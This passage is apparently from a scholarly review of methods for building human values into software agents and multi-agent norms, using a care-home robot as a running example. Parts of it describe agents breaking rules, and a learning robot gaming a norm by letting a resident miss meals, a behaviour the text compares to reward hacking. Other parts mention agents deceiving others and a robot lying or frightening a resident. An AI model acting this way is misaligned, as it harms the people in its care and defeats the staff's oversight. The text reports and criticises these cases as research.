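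The frozen meal can also win under the printed formula if the user's situation is different. For someone with plenty of money who has long gone without the things they enjoy, with states of 20 for desire, 80 for health, 110 for wealth and 50 for sustainability, local pizza scores 5,951 and the frozen meal 6,225. These four states are the published numbers in another order, so the error may come from a mix-up in the order, but this is only a guess.

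Cranefield and colleagues describe three further cases. They report that the agent chooses the frozen meal when all four values are equally important, and toast when wealth overrides everything. Adding up the weighted changes gives the same results. In the third case, wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability does not matter at all. They report that the multinational's pizza wins because it saves money, but it costs 10 and the frozen meal costs 7. The pizza could win only if desire weighed more than one and a half times as much as health.

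These errors do not invalidate the mechanism, since a solver with the right inputs would minimise whatever formula it received. They do show how hard its choices are to check. Local pizza is a sensible dinner, so nobody who watched the robot serve it would suspect a mistake. The robot's priorities also depend on more than the weights. If a designer tried to please a pizza lover by raising the salience of desire, nothing would change, because the target already prevents desire from affecting the choice.

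### Arguing for an action

Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, have developed an approach that needs far fewer numbers. Their agents construct arguments for and against actions. *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, which they wrote with McBurney, proposes this approach as an extension of the BDI architecture.

The later version in *States, goals and values* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2016) uses a transition system, a map of the possible states of the world with arrows for the actions that lead from one to another. When several agents act at once, each arrow represents a combination of their actions. Each arrow has a label for every value, which shows whether the transition promotes the value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. The labels are on transitions because the same state can be a gain or a loss depending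 on the state before it. For example, having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

An agent argues for an action by filling in a template: in the current circumstances, it should perform a certain action, which will bring about new circumstances, achieve a goal and so promote a value. The care robot might argue that the resident is hungry, so it should order pizza, which will give the resident a meal they like and promote desire. Seventeen critical questions list the ways to attack such an argument. Some concern the facts, such as whether the shop is open. Others concern values, such as whether there is another way to promote the same value, or whether the action has a side effect that demotes a different one. Ordering pizza, for example, is open to the objection that it demotes health.

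Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the agent, or the person it serves, ranks the values. As Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain in *Value-based Argumentation*, an attack fails if the argument under attack rests on a value that ranks higher than the attacking argument's value. The case for pizza therefore survives for a resident who ranks desire above health, but not for one who puts health first. Both residents can follow the reasoning and see that they disagree about the ranking.

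Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the method with an old puzzle. A farmer has to cross a river with a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds, in a boat that holds only one of them besides himself. If he leaves them alone together, the dog will eat the chicken or the chicken will eat the seeds. He cares most about keeping his possessions, then about progress across the river, then about the company of his dog. At the start, only rowing the chicken across promotes a value without demoting a more important one, so he does that and comes back alone. Now taking either the dog or the seeds would be progress, and he takes the dog because he also enjoys its company. He then brings the chicken back, takes the seeds over, returns alone and fetches the chicken.

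The farmer solves the puzzle one step at a time, without planning ahead, but this works largely because of how the designer defined progress. Returning to an earlier state counts against progress, while carrying something back to the first bank counts against it only slightly. Without this distinction, the farmer would have no reason to bring the chicken back rather than return to an earlier state. The designer has built part of the solution into the value. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) avoids some of this by applying the approach to whole plans. A plan that achieves the agent's goal gains a supporting argument from a value it promotes and a blocking argument from a value it demotes.

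Arguments can also expose disagreements that are not visible in a ranking of values. *States, goals and values* describes two women, Mary and Jane, who are each offered a better job on the other side of the world from their partner. Even if they hold the same values and rank them in the same order, Jane may go because she expects success to make her happy, while Mary may stay because she expects separation to make her unhappy. Because each woman's rule for what promotes happiness is written down separately from her ranking, Mary can challenge Jane's rule and ask whether Jane will really be happy so far from her partner. In Cranefield's method, the same disagreement would appear only as two different numbers on a plan.

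A simple ranking cannot weigh a small loss in one value against a large gain in another, so it cannot express the view that a slightly less healthy dinner is acceptable if the resident would enjoy it much more. Simple labels also take no account of how well the agent's situation already satisfies a value. Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, object that one beer may promote happiness while eight lead to a hangover. *States, goals and values* addresses this by counting a value as promoted only while it is below a threshold. This is a form of satisficing, and Cranefield's formula has the same effect. Wyner and colleagues find the thresholds in the transition system too complicated.

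Their own proposal uses values as a filter. The agent gives each value a minimum standard and rejects any action that would bring about something below it. For example, a person with high standards for taste will refuse a bad coffee that someone who cares little about taste would drink. This is simple to calculate, but it gives the agent no way to choose among the remaining plans. It also has a gap, as Wyner and colleagues point out, because an agent that may not create an unacceptable condition can still leave an existing one in place. They describe a stricter version in which the agent must also remove such conditions where it can.

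### Values as rewards

Solvers and arguments both need a description of what each action does. Reinforcement learning lets the agent find out by trial and error. It tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every state, with the aim of collecting as much reward as possible. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, add an ethical reward to the one the agent receives for its own task:

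total reward = task reward + w × ethical reward.

The problem is to find a weight w large enough to make ethical behaviour the best policy, but no larger than necessary.

In their version of the rubbish example, an agent on its way to work can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for every step before that. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. Three policies can be optimal, depending on w. The table gives the expected total for each policy, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

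| Policy | Task reward | Ethical reward | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the ban on hitting others, but do no more than that | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Each threshold is the value of w at which two policies have equal totals. For the last two policies, 1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set w to 7.1 and trained an agent with a standard learning algorithm for 5,000 rounds. The agent learned to use the bin.

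They also prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, some weight makes every optimal policy ethical, provided that ethical behaviour is possible there. None of the other methods has such a guarantee. However, "ethical" here means obeying the stated norms and earning the most ethical reward, so the guarantee is only as good as those norms and rewards. It also covers only optimal policies. At a weight of 7.1, the bin policy has a value of 2.294 and the next-best policy 2.282, so an agent that learned slightly less than perfectly could easily settle on the second. A larger weight would widen the gap but would change the agent's original task more than necessary.

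The first version handles one moral value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend it to several values ranked by importance. The values in their self-driving vehicle example are safety, comfort and achievement, which represents the vehicle's own task. The vehicle learns to drive differently when the ranking changes. According to *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), the approach assumes that achievement never ranks first. This assumption is sensible for a vehicle that might otherwise trade safety for speed, but the designers make it before any learning begins.

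A trained agent of this kind has no representation of civility that it could apply elsewhere. It has learned to take rubbish to the bin, and would need new rewards and new training to behave considerately in a kitchen. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe their work as designing an environment in which a self-interested agent does best by behaving well. This puts the method close to the system level, although it produces a policy inside a single agent. The method also loses much of the advantage of using values, because the agent cannot cite civility as its reason. Some researchers combine learning with argumentation to recover that advantage. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system by Chaput in which judging agents that use argumentation take part in the training.

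### Explaining a choice

Cranefield and colleagues said that values would make an agent's decisions easier to explain, but they left the explanations for later work. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues provide these explanations. They draw on the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their actions by citing beliefs, desires and what he calls valuings, which express a positive or negative feeling about an action or its outcome. BDI agents already have beliefs and desires, so Winikoff and colleagues add valuings in the form of preferences among options.

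Their example is Jo, an academic visiting another university, who wants coffee. The kitchen has free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague, Ann, has good coffee in her office, if she is there. A shop sells very good coffee. To explain why an agent in Jo's position went to the shop, the program works through the tree of goals. Wherever the agent had a choice, it collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled others out, and the preference that decided among the rest. The explanation might be that Jo had money, that Ann was out, and that Jo prefers the shop's coffee to the kitchen's. A listener can then tell which options were unavailable and which one Jo didn't want.

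Winikoff and colleagues tested such explanations in two surveys. In the first, 109 people each ranked five explanations of the same behaviour. Their two favourites both contained valuings, and one also included beliefs. But a vague valuing, which said only that this was the best coffee available, came last in two of the three groups. People wanted to know what the coffee was better than, and in what respect. In the second survey, about a software assistant, the presence of valuings predicted people's preferences more strongly than beliefs, desires or links between steps did.

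This is reasonable evidence that people like explanations in terms of values, but weaker evidence for the larger claim that values let users predict an agent, because the participants ranked explanations and were not asked to predict what the agent would do next. Good explanations could still help designers find errors. Under the published numbers, a truthful explanation for choosing the local pizza would be that it gives the user more of what they already have enough of and does worse than the frozen meal on health, cost and sustainability, which would alert any reader to a problem.

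### Writing the numbers by hand

Montes observes that these ways of reasoning with values require someone to write a lot of information by hand. The tree for a single meal contains 18 numbers for the effects of plans on values, and the designer must add targets, starting states, saliences, a rate of decay and the chance of rain. A robot with hundreds of plans would need thousands of such numbers. They would all have to be on one scale, so that 10 points of health are worth as much as 10 points of wealth when both are equally far from their targets, and it is not obvious how anyone would establish this.

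The zero point is also uncertain. In the meal example, driving to the local pizza company raises sustainability by 7. Driving may well be better for the environment than some alternative, but the formula adds the 7 to the user's current state, as if the trip itself helped the environment. A designer who measured every meal against eating nothing would have given this option a negative number.

Machine learning could take over some of this work. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys 62 studies that use it for planning in BDI agents. In some of them, a learned model selects the best available plan. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), one component of the agent is a language model that receives several proposed plans, along with the agent's value preferences and current state. It has to choose the plan with the greatest expected gain in value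 and justify its choice. This is recognisably Cranefield's method, with the language model's estimates replacing the programmer's annotations.

The hand-coding objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2017, but someone still has to check whether the estimates are right, and they are harder to inspect than 18 numbers on a diagram. A language model's justification also may not describe what produced its answer, whereas Winikoff's program takes its reasons from the same preferences that determined its choice.

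The solver took about 0.23 seconds on an ordinary computer to solve the meal problem, which has 194 variables and 370 constraints. That is fast enough for ordering dinner, but the problem covers one small goal with four possible meals, and Cranefield and colleagues did not test how the time grows with larger trees. Since every new choice can combine with all the others, the time for one meal is a poor guide to how long a robot would need to plan a whole day.

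### Access to the agent

All of these methods require access to the agent's internals or control over its training. Cranefield's translation works on the agent's source code before it runs, so the agent cannot acquire new plans while running. The argument-based approach needs a map of the agent's possible actions, with labels for every value. Rodriguez-Soto's method needs control over the rewards the agent learns from. A company that builds a companion robot for one user has all of this, so the case for putting values in the agent is strongest there.

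The residential home, by contrast, has robots from several makers, and its managers cannot annotate another company's plans or retrain its products. They could buy only from makers who build in the right values, but they would then have to trust the makers' descriptions or test each robot themselves. In an open system, where agents come and go, they may not know who built a newcomer. An agent with good values must still decide whether to obey the system's rules.

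Full access would not solve every problem either, because agents with good values can still get in each other's way. In an example from *States, goals and values*, two trains run on separate tracks that share a narrow tunnel, and they will crash if both enter at once. Each train values progress and safety but puts safety first. When both are waiting at the tunnel, each reasons that entering might cause a crash, so both wait forever. Making them value safety even more would not help. A signal, an agreed convention or a better understanding of the other train would break the deadlock. For example, if the eastbound train counts entering the tunnel as progress only when it knows the way is clear, and the westbound train knows this, the westbound train can safely go first.

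## Agents that decide when to follow norms and what others value

Suppose the residential home has a rule that robots must tell the staff whenever a resident misses a meal. A robot that can only rank meals cannot apply this rule. It also needs to represent the rule and decide whether to obey it, and it can do this well only if it has some idea of what the staff and the resident believe and want. Researchers have extended the BDI agent to reason about norms and to model what others believe and want. These extensions let an agent handle situations that the people who wrote a rule did not foresee, but they also make its behaviour harder to predict.

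### Willingness to comply

The basic BDI architecture has no store for norms. Criado and colleagues added one in 2010, and Szabo and colleagues (2020) then added values from Schwartz's theory. Montes explains how the two parts work together. In Criado's version, each norm concerns a condition, such as "the staff know about the missed meal", and the agent calculates how willing it is to comply. If its willingness is above a threshold, the agent forms a desire to bring the condition about or, for a prohibition, to avoid it. The agent then processes this desire like any other in the usual BDI cycle.

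Szabo and colleagues make an agent's willingness depend on its values. They attach labels to formulas, which are true-or-false statements about the world. Each label records whether the formula promotes or demotes a value, and by how much. The agent combines a formula's labels into one number that measures how well a state where the formula is true fits the agent's value system as a whole.

Suppose the agent combines labels by a weighted sum and its willingness depends on nothing else. Staff knowing about a missed meal promotes health by 0.8 but demotes self-direction by 0.5, because residents may dislike the supervision. One resident gives health a weight of 0.7 and self-direction 0.3, so the total is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.41. Another has weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.24. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first resident's robot is willing to report the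 missed meal.

When the agent forms intentions, it again considers values, checking how well the result of each intention would fit them. The first robot might therefore send the staff a private message instead of announcing the missed meal in the dining room.

Montes considers this design closer to her view than designs that label the norms themselves, because the agent judges a norm by the state that compliance would bring about. But someone still has to write the labels by hand, and each label applies wherever its formula is true. If missing a meal is more dangerous for a resident with diabetes, the programmer needs to write a separate formula for that case. Otherwise, the robot will stay silent when a diabetic resident who values independence misses a meal.

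### Programming an agent that can break a rule

Szabo's design requires a BDI architecture with extra parts. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with existing BDI languages. Its example is an agent that has to get to work and can walk, drive, share a ride or take public transport. Passengers on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine.

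The method has four steps:

1. The programmer turns the norm into a goal with three plans. One plan violates the norm by doing nothing, one complies by buying a ticket, and one covers people to whom the norm does not apply.
2. The programmer links this goal to the agent's existing plans at a point where the agent can still comply. If only the station sells tickets, for example, the link has to come before the agent boards the train.
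3. The programmer describes each plan by the features that matter to the choice, which here are speed, cost and sustainability. The plan that violates the norm carries the expected fine and a loss of reputation. The plan that complies carries the price of the ticket, marked as spending for the public good.
4. While running, the agent chooses a plan to which it prefers no other. Public transport takes on the costs of the norm linked to it, so the agent considers the ticket and the fine before it decides how to travel.

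In the example, the agent prefers faster options and, among equally fast ones, cheaper ones. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so the train counts as being as fast as the car. A ticket costs 1, driving normally costs 2, and the expected fine, given the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a factor that is below 1 if it values public spending and 1 or more if it does not.

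Winikoff and colleagues use this example to demonstrate three kinds of behaviour. The agent values sustainability in all three:

| Situation | Costs the agent compares | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No car, factor 0.5 | Ticket 0.5, fine 1.5 | Takes the train and adds buying a ticket to its plan |
| No car, factor 2 | Ticket 2, fine 1.5 | Takes the train and knowingly travels without a ticket |
| Has a car that is cheaper to run than either the ticket or the fine, factor 1 | Ticket 1, fine 1.5, driving less than 1 | Switches plans and drives |

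Without the norm, the third agent, which values sustainability, would have taken the train because it would have seen no disadvantage in doing so. The rule about tickets therefore led it to travel by car. Whoever wrote such a rule would probably not have expected this, and a programmer could use the method to look for similar side effects before introducing a norm.

The second agent knowingly breaks the norm by travelling without a ticket, more because it places so little value on public spending than for the sake of a value. An indifferent agent, with a factor of 1, would still buy the ticket, because the agent cheats only when the factor exceeds 1.5. The loss of reputation makes no difference, because the preferences in the example compare only speed and cost.

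Another example comes closer to a justified violation. An employer limits working from home to three days a week and wants people to attend certain meetings in person. An agent that has used up its three days sets out for the office, but the journey fails and it is now late for a meeting. It ranks being on time above being in the office, so it decides to work from home after all and breaks the norm.

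Winikoff and colleagues show that a programmer can change norms without rewriting the rest of the agent. For instance, the programmer can exempt children under five from the ticket rule just by changing the definition of "passenger". Prohibitions on states are harder. An agent that must not be on a train without a ticket has to foresee which actions would lead to that state, and BDI platforms do not look ahead like this. As a workaround, they suggest forbidding boarding without a ticket, which usually has the same effect.

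The method has so far produced one small system, and nobody has measured how much it slows an agent down. The method also cannot yet add norms while the agent is running. This would be a serious limitation in the residential home, where the committee may change the house rules at any time.

### Working out what others believe

Montes objects that agents of this kind reason as if they were alone. Their designers give them a fixed set of values at the start and no way to see a situation from anyone else's position. People do this through theory of mind, the ability to interpret others in terms of their beliefs, desires and other mental states. *Combining Theory of Mind and Abductive Reasoning in Agent-Oriented Programming* (Montes, Luck and colleagues, 2024) describes TomAbd, a BDI agent with a version of this ability.

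When agent i sees agent j do something, it goes through these steps:

1. Agent i sets its own beliefs aside and adopts those it thinks j has. If T_i is i's own set of facts and rules, its estimate of j's beliefs is T_ij = {φ : T_i ⊨ believes(j, φ)}. This is the set of all statements φ for which T_i implies that j believes φ.
2. From j's position, it looks for missing beliefs that would explain the action, given the rules by which it thinks j chooses what to do. This backward reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation is called abduction.
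3. It discards explanations that are impossible or add nothing new.
4. It returns to its own beliefs, checks the remaining explanations against them, and can then add what it has learned.

Agent i can repeat the first step to estimate what agent j thinks a third agent believes, and so on without limit. Montes reports that de Weerd and colleagues found clear benefits from the first two levels in competitive games, but that the complexity of further levels outweighed their benefits.

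Montes and colleagues tested TomAbd on Hanabi, a cooperative card game for two to five players. The team builds a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. It scores a point for each card it plays correctly, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend one of a limited number of tokens to tell a teammate which of that teammate's cards have a certain colour or number.

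Suppose the red stack has reached 3, and Alice tells Cathy that Cathy's rightmost card is her only red one. Taken literally, the hint is only about colour. But if Cathy considers Alice's perspective and assumes that Alice hints at cards that are ready to play, the best explanation is that the card is a red 4.

In the experiment, all players in a team used the same agent model and strategy. Theory of mind raised the team's final score, made its hints more efficient and reduced the players' uncertainty. TomAbd agents follow a strategy written in advance. Other programs of this type have difficulty averaging 20 points in teams of identical players. Programs that learn the game average about 23, and the best combination of the two methods has reached 24.6.

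An agent can explain a teammate's move only if it knows roughly how the teammate chooses moves. The experiment made this easier because every teammate chose moves in the same way as the agent itself. Robots from several makers would not have this advantage.

Hanabi also provides no evidence that an agent can work out what others value. All the players want the same thing and know it, so only their beliefs can differ. Outside the game, an action can often be explained by either beliefs or values. For example, a resident who refuses pizza may think it contains nuts, or may put health first. The robot would need to ask, or observe more of the resident's choices, to tell which explanation is right.

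Montes considers values a particular kind of belief, which suggests that BDI methods for estimating what others believe could also estimate what they value. But in her 2023 review of these methods, she found none that specifically estimated values. Besides knowing which values someone holds, an agent needs to know what those values mean to that person in practice. If a resident thinks of health as freedom from pain and the robot takes it to mean losing weight, the robot will misread much of what the resident does. Montes's later proposal, in which agents judge norms by each other's values, depends on getting such estimates right.

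Montes acknowledges that an agent can model other minds well without being considerate, and points out that researchers have mostly used such models in competitive settings. Panisson and colleagues, for instance, used theory of mind to build agents that deceive others. A robot that knew a resident was afraid of hospitals could use this knowledge to comfort them or to frighten them into eating.

### Giving reasons for a violation

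An agent that breaks a norm can also try to justify itself to those who see it do so. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) built agents called Exanna that choose reasons to suit both their own values and the observer's. In their example, Bella comes to the office without a mask because there is no risk of infection and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice also cares about health, so Bella mentions only that there is no risk and keeps her skin condition private. Alice accepts the reason if, given Bella's information, she would have made the same choice.

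In the simulation, 200 agents moved among homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital during a pandemic. At each step, an agent had a 50 per cent chance of meeting another agent in the same place. It then decided whether to wear a mask, gave its reasons and received approval or disapproval. Half the agents valued only health and the rest only freedom, which here meant following their own preference about masks. The norms were conventions, which Tzeng and colleagues counted as established once more than 90 per cent of agents followed them.

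Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies, running each ten times for 30,000 steps. In the Share-All society, agents revealed everything they knew about their situation. In the Share-Rules society, they revealed the rule behind their decision. In the Exanna society, they also revealed the rule, but left out private facts unrelated to either side's values.

| Average result | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
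|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Payoff from own actions and others' reactions (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information withheld (0 to 1) | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Departure from the agent's own goal (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The difference in privacy follows largely from the design, since Share-All agents withhold nothing by definition. Exanna agents withheld a quarter of their private information without having more of their reasons rejected, which is the more informative result.

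The rise in acceptance is only two percentage points. The paper reports the same effect sizes, 1.80 and 3.11, for acceptance and for payoff, which suggests a copying error and makes it hard to judge the rise against the variation between runs. In a smaller test of five runs, each agent weighted the two values at 0.7 and 0.3. Exanna's lead over Share-All in acceptance was no longer statistically significant, but it still led in payoff, at 0.65 against 0.53.

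Surprisingly, every emergent convention that Tzeng and colleagues list requires wearing a mask, even though half the agents valued only freedom. One convention, which emerged in all three societies, has an agent who would rather not wear a mask put one on when meeting a health-minded colleague in the office, even when there is no risk of infection. This is almost exactly Bella's situation. Tzeng and colleagues also observed that Exanna agents became more willing to depart from their own goals when others rejected their reasons. The improvement in payoff therefore came partly from agents giving way, and better justifications for breaking norms do not fully explain it.

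The simulation also makes two generous assumptions. The first is that agents can identify each other's values, information that TomAbd does not supply. The second is that agents are honest, and observers add whatever they hear to their beliefs. A dishonest agent could tell everyone there was no risk. If it also had a good model of what others value, it would know which lies they would likely accept.

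### The objection to artificial moral agents

*AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (Van de Poel, 2023) offers two reasons why giving agents moral judgement might make them less safe. The first is that machines with real moral intelligence are a long way off, partly because nobody fully understands what human moral ability consists of. This judgement is about the technology of 2023, and progress may overturn it.

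His second reason would still apply if such machines existed. Better design can prevent unintended consequences caused by carelessness. Others result from facts nobody could have known, or from events and choices still in the future, and moral reasoning would not remove either cause. AI agents are especially prone to this second kind because they adapt to their surroundings without human intervention. Van de Poel argues that attempts to increase control over an environment tend to produce more complex and more tightly connected systems, which cope badly with surprises.

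His argument concerns moral agents in general, but it is especially strong when an agent may break a rule for the sake of a value. If every robot in the home reports every missed meal, the staff can take silence to mean that the resident has eaten. Once robots can choose whether to report, silence may also mean that a robot has put the resident's independence first. The staff could tell the difference only if they knew each robot's labels, weights and threshold. Even if a robot always obeys the rule, the staff cannot infer anything from its silence unless they know that it always obeys.

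Learning agents may also find ways around a rule without breaking it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. One form is bringing about circumstances in which the norm no longer applies. For example, suppose robots may enter a bedroom uninvited only if the resident has missed two meals. A robot rewarded for tidying bedrooms might learn to let the resident miss two meals, which would not appear in a log of violations.

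### When to allow a violation

Agents that always follow norms also have unintended consequences. Winikoff and colleagues value norms because people usually follow them, which makes behaviour predictable, but can break them when following them would be unacceptable. During the COVID lockdowns, for example, some people went out because they felt they had to see their families. A care robot with an unbreakable rule against leaving the building could not fetch help if the phones failed. Van de Poel shows that moral agents would bring new surprises, but not that these would be worse than the failures of agents that cannot make exceptions.

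The objection also applies more strongly to some designs than to others. In Winikoff's method, every deliberate violation is a plan that a programmer has written, so a reviewer can list the possible violations before deployment and delete any that are unacceptable. If the violation plan were deleted, the agent in the example would buy a ticket whenever it took the train as a passenger. If the programmer left out the norm itself, the agent would break it unintentionally by travelling without a ticket. In Szabo's design, violations depend on a calculation, which a reviewer would have to check for every combination of weights that residents might have. Exanna agents learn their own rules, so a reviewer has no complete list to check in advance. Of the three designs, Exanna comes closest to the adaptive systems that worry Van de Poel.

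Van de Poel's own remedy is to keep people in control of how such systems change. He proposes that designers build in "meta-values", including reversibility, transparency and accountability, as hard constraints that later learning cannot remove. For example, a robot could store earlier versions of itself so that people can go back to one if its behaviour gets worse. People would also need to be able to find out how and why it changed. He leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off this list because their meaning depends more on context and may change.

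These safeguards suit gradual changes in behaviour better than single decisions, because restoring an earlier version of a robot doesn't undo what it has already done. Regimentation is safer where one violation could kill someone, such as giving nuts to a resident who is allergic to them.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* instead proposes having normative advisors supervise the agent. One part of the system learns to carry out the task, while the advisors use explicit arguments to decide whether a norm applies in the situation. In one of the designs it builds on, these arguments come from parties such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The part that learns the task could benefit from an exception to a norm, so it does not decide whether to grant one. Van de Poel's doubts also apply to the advisors, since they are moral reasoners too, but people can at least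 read their arguments.

A simpler solution for missed meals would be a second rule requiring a robot that decides not to report one to tell the staff that it is withholding information at the resident's request. Residents would keep some privacy, and staff could again take silence to mean that the resident had eaten. This works only if no robot can break the second rule, however highly its resident values independence.

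## Values in the rules: selecting and computing norms

Designers who take the system-level approach try to promote values through rules, however the agents work internally. For example, the managers of the residential home cannot tell or change how a visiting robot weighs health against independence, but they can decide what the kitchen hatch releases, what robots must report and what happens to a robot that does not comply.

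### The case for rules

Montes and Sierra begin by noting that the host of an open system usually cannot inspect or rewrite the agents that enter it. But the host controls the environment in which they act, and in software it can often make breaking a rule impossible, as when a payment platform blocks a forbidden transfer. A rule enforced this way binds even agents whose makers lied about the values they built in.

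Some values are also impossible for a single agent to achieve alone. Equality of wealth, for example, is a property of a whole population. An agent that valued equality could give its own money away, but this would barely change the distribution, and the agent could not tax anyone else. A tax rule can change the distribution even if no agent cares about equality.

Rules are also easier to examine for the people they affect. Residents can read and dispute a page of house rules, but they could not do this with thousands of numbers attached to the plans of robots from several makers.

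Researchers first used norms of this kind to keep teams of robots from getting in each other's way. Using them to promote moral values is more recent and requires a way to find out which norms would do so. Serramia and colleagues select norms from a list that people have written. Montes and Sierra take the general form of the norms as given and calculate the numbers in them, such as tax rates and fines.

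### Selecting norms from a list

*A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) describes how to find the sound set of norms that best fits a decision maker's ranking of values. A set is sound if it contains no conflicts and no redundancy. The decision maker provides the ranking, a list of acceptable norms, and a record of which values each norm supports, and also states how the norms are related. Two norms are exclusive if they cannot both be in force, and substitutable if they serve the same purpose. One norm generalises another if it regulates the same action for more people.

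Suppose the home's committee is considering three norms:

- **Consent:** robots must not tell staff what a resident eats unless the resident agrees. This supports privacy.
- **Reporting:** robots must tell staff about every missed meal. This supports health.
- **Prescription:** robots must not serve food that a resident's prescription excludes. This also supports health.

Consent and reporting are exclusive, and the committee ranks privacy above health. The method first ranks the norms by the values they support, so consent comes first and the other two tie. It then turns the ranking into weights. Norms in the lowest rank have a weight of 1, and a norm in any higher rank has a weight one greater than that of all lower-ranked norms together. The two health norms therefore weigh 1 each, and consent weighs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If each x is 1 for a norm the committee adopts and 0 otherwise, the problem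 is to

maximise 3x(consent) + x(reporting) + x(prescription), where x(consent) + x(reporting) ≤ 1.

The table shows the scores and those for a committee that ranks health first, where each health norm has a weight of 2 and consent has a weight of 1.

| Norms adopted | Score if privacy ranks first | Score if health ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and prescription | 4 | 3 |
| Reporting and prescription | 2 | 4 |
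| Consent only | 3 | 1 |
| Reporting only, or prescription only | 1 | 2 |
| Any set with both consent and reporting | not sound | not sound |

The first committee adopts consent and prescription, and the second adopts reporting and prescription. Serramia and colleagues use an abstract example with the same structure and prove that the sound set that comes first in their ranking always gets the highest score.

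These weights correct a fault in an earlier method. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, gave each value a utility and added up the utilities of the values supported by each norm in a set. The 2020 paper illustrates the fault with border control at an airport. One norm lets everyone cross freely, which supports free movement. Six others support safety by requiring such things as a passport, a security check or a customs form. If the authority ranks free movement first, that value has a utility of 2 and safety has a utility of 1. A sound set can contain three of the safety norms, for a total of 3, so the earlier method chooses safety despite the authority's preference. The newer method gives the free-movement norm a weight of 7 and therefore chooses it.

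In *Value-aligned AI*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar describe the problem of "mediocre norms". Each of these norms contributes little, but enough of them can outweigh a norm that supports the most important value.

The newer method has the opposite fault, because no number of lower-ranked norms can outweigh a single higher-ranked one. If the committee ranks privacy only slightly above health, a trivial privacy norm would still exclude any number of conflicting norms that prevent choking or poisoning. The 2020 version records whether a norm supports a value, but not how strongly. Serramia and colleagues point out that the method could add labels for degrees of support, but this kind of ranking would still give the higher value absolute priority.

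Both versions also depend heavily on how people draw up the list. In the 2018 version of the airport example, nobody had marked free crossing as incompatible with requiring only local residents to fill in a form with passport information. One of the two best sets that Serramia and colleagues report therefore lets everyone cross freely while requiring locals to fill in the form. The 2020 version adds the missing conflict, but because it counts norms, it scores a form for all travellers the same as a form for foreigners only. It therefore wouldn't help an authority that ranked safety first choose between them.

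### How far selection scales

Seven candidate norms allow 2⁷ = 128 possible sets, and each further norm doubles the number. The selection problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Serramia and colleagues nevertheless found that a standard commercial solver could handle large lists. They first generated 27,000 problems without values, in which the solver weighed the number of norms represented against their cost. In the hardest settings, the solver averaged 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Problems took longest when the norms had many conflicts and few generalisations.

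Adding values made little difference to the solving time. With 5,000 norms, the median was 199 seconds without values and between 191 and 227 seconds with them. Serramia and colleagues mention a French website where citizens had proposed 1,411 articles of law in 11 consultations by November 2017, a number the solver can easily handle.

These times are for the additive method. In the ranking method, the weights grow very quickly as ranks are added. With ten ranks of nine norms each, a norm in the top rank needs a weight of one billion. With twenty ranks it needs 10¹⁹, which has more digits than solvers normally store. A designer could avoid such large weights by optimising one rank at a time, starting at the top.

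Speed does not help if the record of which norms support which values is wrong, and neither method checks that record against what happens after people adopt the norms.

### Scoring norms by their outcomes

Montes and Sierra use a simulation to estimate how far a set of norms supports a value. They call the result the degree of alignment:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)].

Here N is the set of norms, f_v is the scoring function that grounds the value v, and E is the expectation, estimated by averaging over many simulated runs. To find good norms, the designer writes rules with adjustable numbers, chooses f_v, and searches for the numbers that give the highest alignment.

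Their example is a society of 200 agents, each of which starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. In every round, the simulation sorts the agents by wealth into five segments of 40. Ten of the agents are evaders, who always try to avoid paying tax. Four norms govern each round:

1. Each segment pays a certain percentage of its wealth into a common fund.
2. The fund grows by 5 per cent, and each segment receives a certain share of it, which its members split equally. The five shares add up to 100 per cent.
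3. The authorities catch each evader with a certain probability, which cannot exceed one half because enforcement is difficult.
4. An evader who is caught pays the tax plus a fine, up to everything it owns.

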